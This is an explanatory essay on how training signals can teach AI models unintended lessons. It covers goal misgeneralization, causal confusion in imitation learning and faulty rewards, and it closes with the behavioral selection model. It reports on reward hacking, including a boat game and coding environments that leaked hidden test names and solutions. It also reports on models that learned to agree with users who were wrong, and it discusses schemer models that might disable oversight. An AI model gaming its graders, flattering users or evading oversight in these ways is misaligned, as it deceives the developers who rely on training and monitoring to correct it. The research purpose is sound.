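# Stating in advance what a training signal is meant to teach an AI model

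## How a training signal can teach the wrong lesson

Developers shape an AI model's behavior through training rather than by writing out rules. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and changes those values a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to what the developers want. A training signal is whatever determines which outputs this process makes more likely, such as human demonstrations, a score computed by a program, or another model's evaluation. Developers choose a signal to teach one particular thing, but the outputs that do well in training tend to share several properties, and the model can learn one that the developers did not intend.

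Demonstrations are the simplest training signal. In supervised learning, people supply situations paired with the right responses, such as a question with a good answer, or a view of the road with what the driver did. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make those responses more probable. The demonstrations show what the person did but not why, so a driving system can learn to brake in response to something that merely accompanies the driver's reason for braking. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

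Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score a model's attempts, not a set of right answers. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in any situation. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a math problem, and a program that checks the final result gives two of them a 1 and two a 0. A common kind of training step makes the two answers above the average of 0.5 more likely and the two below it less likely. The step applies to each answer as a whole, including its reasoning, length, tone and layout, because the reward is a single number that doesn't show which part earned it.

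When a program can't check the quality they want, such as whether a reply was considerate, developers use a reward model. They ask people (or another AI model) which of two answers is better, train a second network to give the preferred answer the higher score, and use that network's scores as the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, distinguishes two kinds of reward. The ground-truth reward would express exactly what the developers intend, but usually nobody can write it down. The proxy reward is the one they can compute, such as a reward model's score. Training raises the average proxy reward, on the assumption that the ground-truth reward will rise with it.

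Current frontier models go through several stages of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the typical ones: pre-training without human labels, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning against rewards that a program can verify. Each stage has its own signal and changes the model that the earlier stages produced.

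A high training score is evidence that the model does well in situations like those in training. How it generalizes to other situations depends on which rule it learned, and more than one rule can produce the same score. The intended feature is the property that developers want the signal to reward, and a rival feature is another property that accompanies it in training. If the two appear together in every training example, a policy that follows the rival feature gets exactly as much reward as one that follows the intended feature. The reward then can't favor the intended feature or show developers which one the policy follows, no matter how many more examples of the same kind they add.

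### The coin experiment

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character touches an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

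Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of a video game for 200 million time steps. Every level had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agent without further training. It still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

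Langosco and colleagues write R for the intended reward (get the coin) and R′ for a rival (get to the right). In the training levels, a policy that maximizes R′ also maximizes R. When the coin is moved, the agent still heads right, as a maximizer of R′ would. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system outside its training conditions stops doing anything useful. They think goal misgeneralization is more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

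An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%, and the small gap could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong's company was promoting its own remedy, and the paper's scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check with an invisible coin and found that their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to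 it would, so saying that the agent ignores the coin slightly overstates the result.

The remedy had the algorithm explore the new levels without any reward and produce two candidate goals. A person then picked the right one from a pair of images. After some further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person supplied one bit of information that the original training levels did not contain, namely which goal the developers had meant.

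The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" fits better than "go to the wall". The agent's network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to steer training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same training run, with a correct reward, had therefore taught two parts of the system different wrong lessons.

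Langosco and colleagues also found that the failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Without changing the reward, they had added a few cases in which the intended feature and the competing one no longer coincided. This takes little effort if somebody has thought of the competing feature, but it is not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese near the upper right corner, the researchers varied the cheese's position over a larger and larger region, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Other researchers have looked for training methods that are less prone to the error in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports better results in simple grid worlds from choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent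 got, than from varying the levels at random.

When more than one goal fits the training data equally well, the learner's own biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn an unintended goal when that goal is easier to learn, for instance because it is simpler or comes up more often than the intended one. It can be hard to predict which feature is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring color to shape. Brown and Young trained over a hundred agents to find colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color. They also found that goals from a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different target, so the last signal a model received may not explain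 what it pursues.

The coin experiment has a counterpart in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school math problems into four-option training questions with the correct answer always at option A. The reward was accurate on every question. On 135 new questions with the options shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 0.82 to 0.31, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, while its share of A answers rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, kept at least some of its mathematical skill, since it often worked out the right number and then chose a wrong option. An AI judge found this in about 66% of cases, but a stricter numerical check found it in only 19%. Some larger models in the same family kept most of their accuracy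 under the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine what a model learned.

Mishra and colleagues deliberately built the coincidence into their training questions. CoinRun already contained it, because the original game puts the coin at the far right of every level, and Langosco and colleagues added the test levels that exposed it. The two experiments show that a correct signal can teach the wrong thing, but not how often that happens in ordinary training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects further cases. According to its companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, some of the game worlds needed a good deal of adjustment before the effect appeared cleanly, other ideas never produced it, and two of the examples needed no adjustment.

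### Faulty signals and faulty lessons

The coin reward was right, but the model learned something else from it. A signal can also reward the wrong thing, as in the classic case of the boat-racing game Coast Runners. As Google DeepMind (2020) explains, the developers wanted the boat to finish the race as fast as possible, but the agent also received reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, which the agent learned to do. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) reports that it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

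In principle, developers can distinguish a badly specified reward from misgeneralization by working out how the training signal would have scored the unwanted behavior. Langosco and colleagues point out that behavior from a badly specified reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. For example, the boat earns many points by circling, but the agent that runs past the coin earns none. Developers can repair a badly specified reward by changing what it rewards. The coin reward had nothing wrong with it, so the training levels or the method had to change instead.

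The literature has several names for each failure, all less plain than "faulty signal" and "faulty lesson", and sources use some of them differently. Faulty signals are called specification gaming, reward hacking or outer misalignment, and faulty lessons are called goal misgeneralization or inner misalignment. The essay *Reward Function Design* uses the terms in roughly this way but warns that some have conflicting definitions. Sources also disagree about underspecification, meaning a specification that leaves the goal open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as the source of goal misgeneralization, while Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), call it a frequent cause of faulty signals.

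The scoring test is harder to apply when the training signal comes from human judgments. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. The people who rated its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so the signal itself may have rewarded such advice. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking whether those raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model learned the wrong lesson from a correct signal. Otherwise, the signal was at fault. When asked, InstructGPT's developers could only guess that some raters would have scored such answers high and others low. The post predicts that such questions will get harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

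Both failures can also occur together, and something close to that happened at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. One reward, meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select, was faulty because it favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Part of this spread may have come from later training on text that earlier models had written, rather than from generalization. OpenAI found the cause months after users first complained, and by then it had already begun to train the next model.

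A model's overuse of a stray word is easy to notice, but other wrong lessons may not show while the training signal is in use. For example, a model might learn to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. If the grader is good, the model's answers could look the same as those of a model that had learned what the developers meant.

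One response is for developers to write down, before training, which features the signal should respond to, what behavior the model should learn from it and why, and which test results would show that this account is wrong. This practice has no settled name or literature of its own. Does writing this down first help anyone find out which lesson the model learned?

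## Causal confusion: why the data cannot say which feature was meant

The case for a written account rests partly on a limit of training data. Researchers have studied that limit most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, is supervised learning on those demonstrations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a problem in which "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". They call this causal misidentification, but later work mostly calls it causal confusion. The definition requires the mistake about causes to result in a failure, so a policy that used the wrong feature but never met a situation where this mattered would not count as confused.

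### The brake light

Suppose an engineer trains two networks of the same design on the same recordings of a person driving. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both networks reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when A brakes, so A never starts braking.

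The light predicts braking so well because braking lasts for many video frames. A driver who is braking in one frame was almost always braking in the frame before, so the light is already on. A pedestrian in the road and a light on the dashboard lead to different predictions only around the start or end of a stop. A network that follows the light gets nearly all the remaining frames right, both in the training recordings and in new recordings of the same driver. The usual check on a trained model, its error on examples held back from training, therefore does not reveal the problem.

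Extra information normally does little harm, since a network can learn to ignore what it doesn't need. Here the extra input supplied a second rule, which fits the demonstrations about as well as the right one but fails once the network's own actions switch the light on and off. De Haan and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities, where A is the expert's action and X is the observation. Recordings give p(A | X), which for the light is how often the driver brakes when it is on. A robust policy needs p(A | do(X)), which is how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand and changed nothing else. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets all the do-probabilities right must have identified the true causes.

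A more sophisticated statistical analysis of the recordings does not necessarily help. In MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, de Haan and colleagues gave the policy two inputs that caused the expert's action and one, the previous action, that did not. They measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits and the previous action carried 0.654, so the previous action was a better predictor than one of the causes. A standard method for finding causes checks whether an input adds information once the previous step is known. By that test all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits, which would mean that none of them was a cause. The test fails because the car's previous state and action exactly determine its current state, so the current state adds no information once they are known.

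De Haan and colleagues built causal confusion into five standard tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a digit printed on the screen. Policies trained on either version had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when the policies had to act, those trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

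### Choosing the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose listing the possible answers and then testing them. They first separate the observation into factors, such as the positions of the ball and the paddles in Pong. In simple tasks, these factors already come as separate numbers. For the Atari games, the researchers trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each would track one factor. Each candidate causal graph is a list G of ones and zeros, with a one for every factor assumed to influence the expert. There are 2ⁿ possible graphs for n factors, or more than a billion for 30 factors.

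Training a billion separate policies is infeasible, so a single network represents all of them. Its input is [X ⊙ G, G], which is each factor multiplied by the corresponding entry of G, followed by G itself. The multiplication sets excluded factors to zero, and the copy of G lets the network distinguish an excluded factor from one whose value is zero. Training repeatedly draws new graphs at random, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the factors. De Haan and colleagues also tried favoring the graphs that fit the demonstrations best, but this brought only small gains.

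The algorithm uses interventions to choose between graphs. If the task has a reward, the algorithm picks a graph, runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on the totals so far gives each factor a weight, and the algorithm draws its next graph with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the list of weights. Factors associated with high rewards therefore appear more often, and at the end the algorithm keeps the most probable graph. If an expert is available instead, the algorithm finds the situations where the policies for different graphs disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each graph by how well its policy matches the answers.

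On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost performance. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a competing method, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, trial runs made the policy perform as well as one that had never received the misleading digit. Expert queries worked on the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. The method also needs the right factors to choose from. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed causes with the irrelevant action, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

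### Stopped cars and copied actions

De Haan and colleagues added the misleading input to their five tasks themselves, so the results show what can happen, not how common it is. Driving research has cases where nobody added an input to mislead the policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than a policy without it. When driving, however, it covered only a little over half the other policy's distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

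Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found what they call the inertia problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car that is standing still in one frame of the training data is nearly always standing still in the next, so the cloned policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. The policy needs the speed input to decide when to accelerate or brake, so the researchers kept it and made the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and open road. They had 100 hours of driving to train on, but beyond a certain amount, adding data helped less and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar conditions. They attribute this to a few simple behaviors growing faster than variety as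 driving data is added.

A fix for inertia can also look better than it is. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts a trip as an inertia failure if the car barely moves for at least the last 15 seconds before time runs out. A policy that presses the accelerator harder fails less often by this measure but hits more cars, so the paper adds the inertia failure rate and the collision rate.

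*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these cases to a single rival feature, the expert's previous action. In a recording of a driver who waits at a red light and then pulls away, a policy that always repeats the last action correctly predicts the driver's action in every frame except the one where the light changes. If it drove the car, though, it would never leave the intersection. The policy doesn't need a direct record of the last action, because it can often infer it from two successive camera frames.

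Wen and colleagues looked for this copycat problem in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities so that a policy would need past frames, and cloned an expert from pairs of frames. They also trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The clones were more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the clone as for the expert. More predictable clones also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

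Wen and colleagues' remedy removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation, except for what that action shares with the next one. This raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper (the expert scored 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 in a two-legged walking task (the expert scored 2,428). It made little difference in a humanoid task. De Haan and colleagues' method scored only 145 and 474 in the first two tasks, probably because it could not separate the more complicated inputs into clean factors. Wen and colleagues had an easier problem because they knew in advance which feature to suppress. Discarding the past frames would not have solved it, because even the plain clone did better with two frames than with one in five of the six tasks.

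### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model can pick up the wrong feature before any policy trains on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with simulated robots. Their reward models learned from pairs of attempts at a task, each with a label for the better attempt. If r(A) and r(B) are the total scores that the model gives to two attempts, the probability that B is the better one is

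e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The labels came from a known reward function rather than from people, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true one.

Each reward model had 52,326 comparisons and all the inputs it needed to work out the true reward. One policy was then trained on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

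| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the unsuccessful policies higher than the successful ones, so the rewards caused the failures, not the subsequent training. For instance, the arm spun very fast instead of reaching for the target because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data.

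In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the patient's face from the front, so moving closer to the mouth almost always meant moving further in that direction. The reward model learned to use the signed difference in position instead of the distance, and so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head above a spoon in the mouth. Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that did not affect the true reward. This greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on feeding, where the model had relied in the wrong way on an input that the true reward also depends on.

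They also varied the number of comparisons, from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% to 60.3%, but the scratching robot never succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. The data grew less than the number of comparisons did, because the largest set consists of all pairs among 324 attempts and the smallest of all pairs among 40. Fresh comparisons that included the policy's own latest attempts did not solve the problem either, even after 50 rounds. Half Cheetah, a running robot, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs, and the learned reward came out roughly right with the two larger data sets.

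### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a policy receives in use and those in its training data. If a policy brakes once by mistake, its next input reflects the braking, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations the expert never demonstrated. A policy that makes mistakes at a rate ε on the expert's data can make a number of mistakes that grows as T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, that means up to a hundred mistakes instead of one.

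They argue that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues contained no true confounder, because the policy could observe all the variables. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, they say, plain cloning would find the right policy, so they attribute its failures to too little data or an unsuitable network. They cloned experts on seven standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each, and the clones mostly came close to the expert's score, with 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 in Hopper and 4,605 against 4,487 in Half Cheetah. They also report reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had found cloning weak. They accept that an unobserved cause would do harm even with infinite data.

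This dispute is partly about words, since de Haan and colleagues themselves present causal confusion as an effect of a shift in the inputs. More important here is the guarantee's condition that the demonstrations cover every situation. The recordings briefly show the brake light and the pedestrian separately at the start of each stop, so enough data and a good enough network could distinguish them. If two features coincide in every example, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun, the condition is not met and the guarantee does not hold.

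Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, show this for a linear policy. Let M be the matrix of inputs from all the demonstrations, U the matrix of the expert's actions, and W the expert's true weights, so that U = MW. Suppose the expert teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands in the same position relative to a bowl. Because the two positions are tied together, there is some nonzero V for which MV = 0. Then M(W + V) = U, so the weights W + V reproduce the demonstrations exactly as well as W does. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't distinguish the two sets of weights. The two policies produce different actions only when somebody moves the bowl relative to the cup.

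*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper by Guo, Dong and colleagues (November 2026), describes a shortcut that more data cannot remove, for a different reason. The method leaves a large robot-control model unchanged and trains a small module to correct it. When the robot makes a mistake, an operator takes over, and the module learns to output the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had planned. If the module is shown the planned action it has to correct, it can copy that action with its sign reversed, which cancels the large model's contribution and leaves the module to learn the operator's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that this training problem is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, for a training set of any size.

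In a simulated task of placing a pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction module raised the rate to 95.0% when the module did not receive the planned action and lowered it to 40.0% when it did, although each figure averages only 10 trials. The researchers interpret this as causal confusion, but their theorem proves only the equivalence. A perfect clone of the operator would do the task well, so the poor result still depends on having a small module and few corrections. More data can improve the clone, but it cannot stop the module from canceling the large model, because that is part of the exact solution. Guo and colleagues prevented the canceling by withholding the planned action from the module and giving it only the size of the planned movement. They could justify this because they knew the operator responds to the scene, not to an action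 the robot never carried out.

### Asking people what mattered

Guo and colleagues note that repeatedly asking the expert is expensive, and that without it, each known instance of causal confusion has needed its own fix. Two projects from 2025 instead have the person who gives the demonstrations indicate what matters in them.

For *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the gaze data into a map of the important parts of each image, and during training they penalized any mismatch between this map and the activity inside the policy network. The policy needs no gaze data once it is in use. In games with the previous action printed on the screen, the method scored on average 27.1% above plain cloning, compared with 17.9% for the best existing method they tested.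 It recovered only part of the lost performance. In Demon Attack, the printed action lowered plain cloning's score from 734 to 263, and adding gaze raised it to 437. The method assumes that people look only at what matters, which the researchers concede is not always true. They also say it is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading feature is in the sequence of actions rather than in a part of the image.

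The CIVIL method has the teacher attach small markers to the relevant objects and name them aloud. Dai and colleagues use these cues to black out the rest of each training image and to train part of the network to report the marked positions. Further training teaches the robot to extract the same features from ordinary images, so it can work without the markers. In one simulated test, the robot learned to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded with the block in the middle as well, while the other methods succeeded there less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from extra images of randomly arranged scenes, which the method used together with the block's recorded position.

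When two features always vary together in the demonstrations, choosing between them requires information from another source. All of these remedies add such information, through a trial run, an expert's answer, a teacher's gaze or the researchers' own knowledge of which input was misleading.

A developer's written statement of the intended feature is one such outside source, but writing it down does not make the model learn it. The gaze maps and spoken cues had an effect because the researchers built them into the training. A written statement would also need to be built in, for instance as new training cases, a withheld input or an extra penalty. To show which feature a model has already learned, someone would have to build a case where the two features differ and predict the result. The statement would also have to be precise. "The reward should depend on the position of the spoon relative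 to the mouth" was true of the faulty feeding reward, and only a prediction about a spoon behind the patient's head would have exposed the error.

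## What a causal story of a training signal has to say

A causal story of a training signal makes definite claims about two causal links and gives reasons for them. The first link is how the output affects the reward, meaning which features of an output would raise or lower its score if somebody changed only those features. The second is how the reward affects the trained model, meaning which features or aims the model will act on after training with that reward. A registration is a dated record of the causal story and the tests that could refute it, fixed before training.

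Let r(x, y) be the reward for output y in response to prompt x. A claim about the first link concerns the difference r(x, y′) − r(x, y), where y′ differs from y in a single feature. Two such outputs form a counterfactual pair, and comparing their rewards is a signal test. Developers can run this test before training because the grader already exists, but they can only predict what the trained model will do. Once they have the model, they can run a model test, in which they change one feature of its input, or one of its beliefs, and see whether its behavior changes.

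### How one link can hold while the other fails

The agent in CoinRun received reward only for collecting coins, but it learned to run right. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced similar failures in language models. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and chose the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. Each rating was correct, but the model came to rely on ambiance and lost accuracy on new reviews where the pattern was reversed. In another data set, a user proposes a solution to a math problem, and the demonstration praises the user, agrees and works through the steps. The user is always right, so every demonstration is accurate, but the training also taught the model to agree with users who were wrong.

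The first claim can also be false while the model learns what its developers wanted. Suppose a grader runs tests on a program and gives full marks if no test reports a failure. A program that quits before the tests start also gets full marks, so the grader does not reward only working code. If the model never happens to write such a program during training, it is never rewarded for one and can still learn to write working code. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think that many current models probably finish training without having tried some of the tricks that the reward would have favored.

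Developers can't count on this, because a model may try more tricks as it gets more capable. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project in reinforcement learning with collective rewards, audited its training environments before the run and still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the version history. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, such as coding problems with an empty description, so not all 305 closed loopholes. Still, a grader that passes a signal test on the first day may fail it later in the run.

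### Training stories

In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed the training story, a format for describing how someone thinks training will go and what sort of model it will produce. A training story has two halves, each with two parts.

The first half, the training goal, describes how the desired model would work internally, in enough detail to imply how it will behave in new situations. It also explains why any model that fits this description would be safe and do the job well. The second half, the training rationale, explains why the training would produce such a model. It lists the constraints that every model produced by the training must meet, such as fitting the training data, and what Hubinger calls nudges, which are reasons to expect the desired model rather than another that meets the same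 constraints.

Hubinger's example is a network that learns to recognize pictures of cats. The goal is a network that uses the same kind of visual cues as people, since nothing in those cues would make it take dangerous actions. One constraint is that the network has to label the training pictures correctly, and a nudge might be that human-like cues are the simplest way to do so. The story also makes it possible to describe a bad outcome, a network that is an agent and values classifying cats for its own sake, which could label the training pictures just as well.

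Part of this story turned out to be wrong, because convolutional networks, the usual design for such a task, rely on different visual cues than people do. Hubinger considers it a strength of training stories that they make claims evidence can contradict. The cat classifier may still be harmless, but anyone who thinks so now needs a different reason.

The division into constraints and nudges also shows a gap in CoinRun, where getting the coin and going right both met the constraint, and nobody had given a reason to expect the agent to learn to get the coin rather than go right.

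Unlike a training story, a registration must make a separate claim about what the signal rewards, which in Hubinger's format is only one ingredient of the rationale. It must also be dated, because a team can write a training story after seeing how the model turned out. Hubinger points out that rationales resting entirely on a learner's biases, such as a preference for simple rules, require getting everything right before training begins, because they include no way to check which goal the model is actually learning. Model tests are meant to supply that check.

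### Several motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris treat the second link as a selection process. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that influences its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that led to well-rewarded actions and weakens the others. A pattern's influence is roughly how much removing it would change the probabilities of the model's actions. One kind of pattern is a motivation, which favors actions the model believes will lead to some result X. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply feelings or long-term plans, since X can be as small as closing a bracket in a line of code.

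Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph to predict which motivations will survive. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The agent's actions affect both quantities, and the reward determines which motivations still have influence when people use the model. That influence has effects in the world, such as long-term power. To make a prediction, they work out what a given motivation would make the agent do, then trace through the graph how far those actions would help the motivation keep its influence.

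Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward figure in the log files. If passing tests is the best way to do this, training strengthens that motivation. If the agent can edit the log files directly, and the edits do not change the reward used in training, training does not strengthen it. Whether training strengthens the motivation therefore depends on what the agent can do in its environment.

Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in this graph:

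- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris place it in a wider class of fitness-seekers, which want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it.
- A schemer wants something that influence in deployment would bring, such as long-term power, and collects reward as a means to it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another, which together produce the highest reward.

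All three lead to the same behavior in training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to the original essay, stresses that they can lead to very different behavior afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight once the stakes are high enough. A patchwork tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue any such unfamiliar strategy competently.

The motivation developers intend is often not among the three. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about correct code scores lower than one that also satisfies the wrong tests. Training then works against the intended motivation, though it may not remove it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence, here the reward, and the starting assumptions. Those assumptions include the habits a model brings from pre-training and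 preferences for motivations that take few parameters to represent or little reasoning to apply. In Hubinger's terms these are nudges, and a causal story has to include them whenever several motivations earn the same reward.

Training may also change what a model believes rather than what it wants. Suppose a well-meaning agent loses reward because it won't write a program that just prints the answer a faulty test expects. It could come to want such programs, or it could conclude that its developers want them. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the two outcomes differ when developers convince the agent that they don't want these programs. An agent that had only been mistaken about what its developers wanted should then stop writing them.

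The selection model ignores the order of events in training, but an AI model that gets caught at a trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. It also leaves out two possibilities that *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* raises: that a model's own reflection might be the main source of its motivations, and that models may influence one another in something like a culture. The graph is therefore more useful for listing rival aims than for deciding among them.

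### Does reward become the goal?

Researchers disagree about how likely a model is to become a reward-seeker. Some expect powerful models to pursue reward for its own sake. Others hold that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal, a view Alex Turner put forward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash gives it a tendency to grab trash when it sees some, and the robot need not have any notion of reward.

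The main argument for expecting a model to seek reward is that it may meet an unfamiliar task where it has no habit to follow but can tell what would score well. Training then strengthens whatever general motivation led it to use that knowledge. A single general motivation may also take up less of the network than many special ones. But habits are faster, because the model doesn't have to reason about reward each time. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motivation for each could be enough. Current language models also fall well short of the highest reward they could get, and much of their behavior still comes from pre-training.

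*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence that reward hacking has a precursor. It uses a fixed set of coding problems to measure how far a model has internalized the proxy reward. This measure began to rise about 40 training steps before the model started to exploit its grader, and about 45 steps before it gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Across saved versions of the model, the measure accounted for 77% of the variation in those answers. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate anyway, so the timing is more informative than the correlation. The timing fits the idea that a model first learns about the reward and then acts on it, but a habit that was slowly gaining strength might also show up early in the measure.

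A causal story can make the disagreement testable by predicting how the model will behave when its beliefs about the grader change. If developers persuade a model that the grader now rewards something else, a reward-seeker should change its behavior, while a model acting from habit should not. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe "honest tests," in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence in deployment should decline because accepting would expose it. A model that had learned the intended lesson should also decline, so the test can detect reward-seekers but cannot distinguish between the other two.

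### The same behavior under a different instruction

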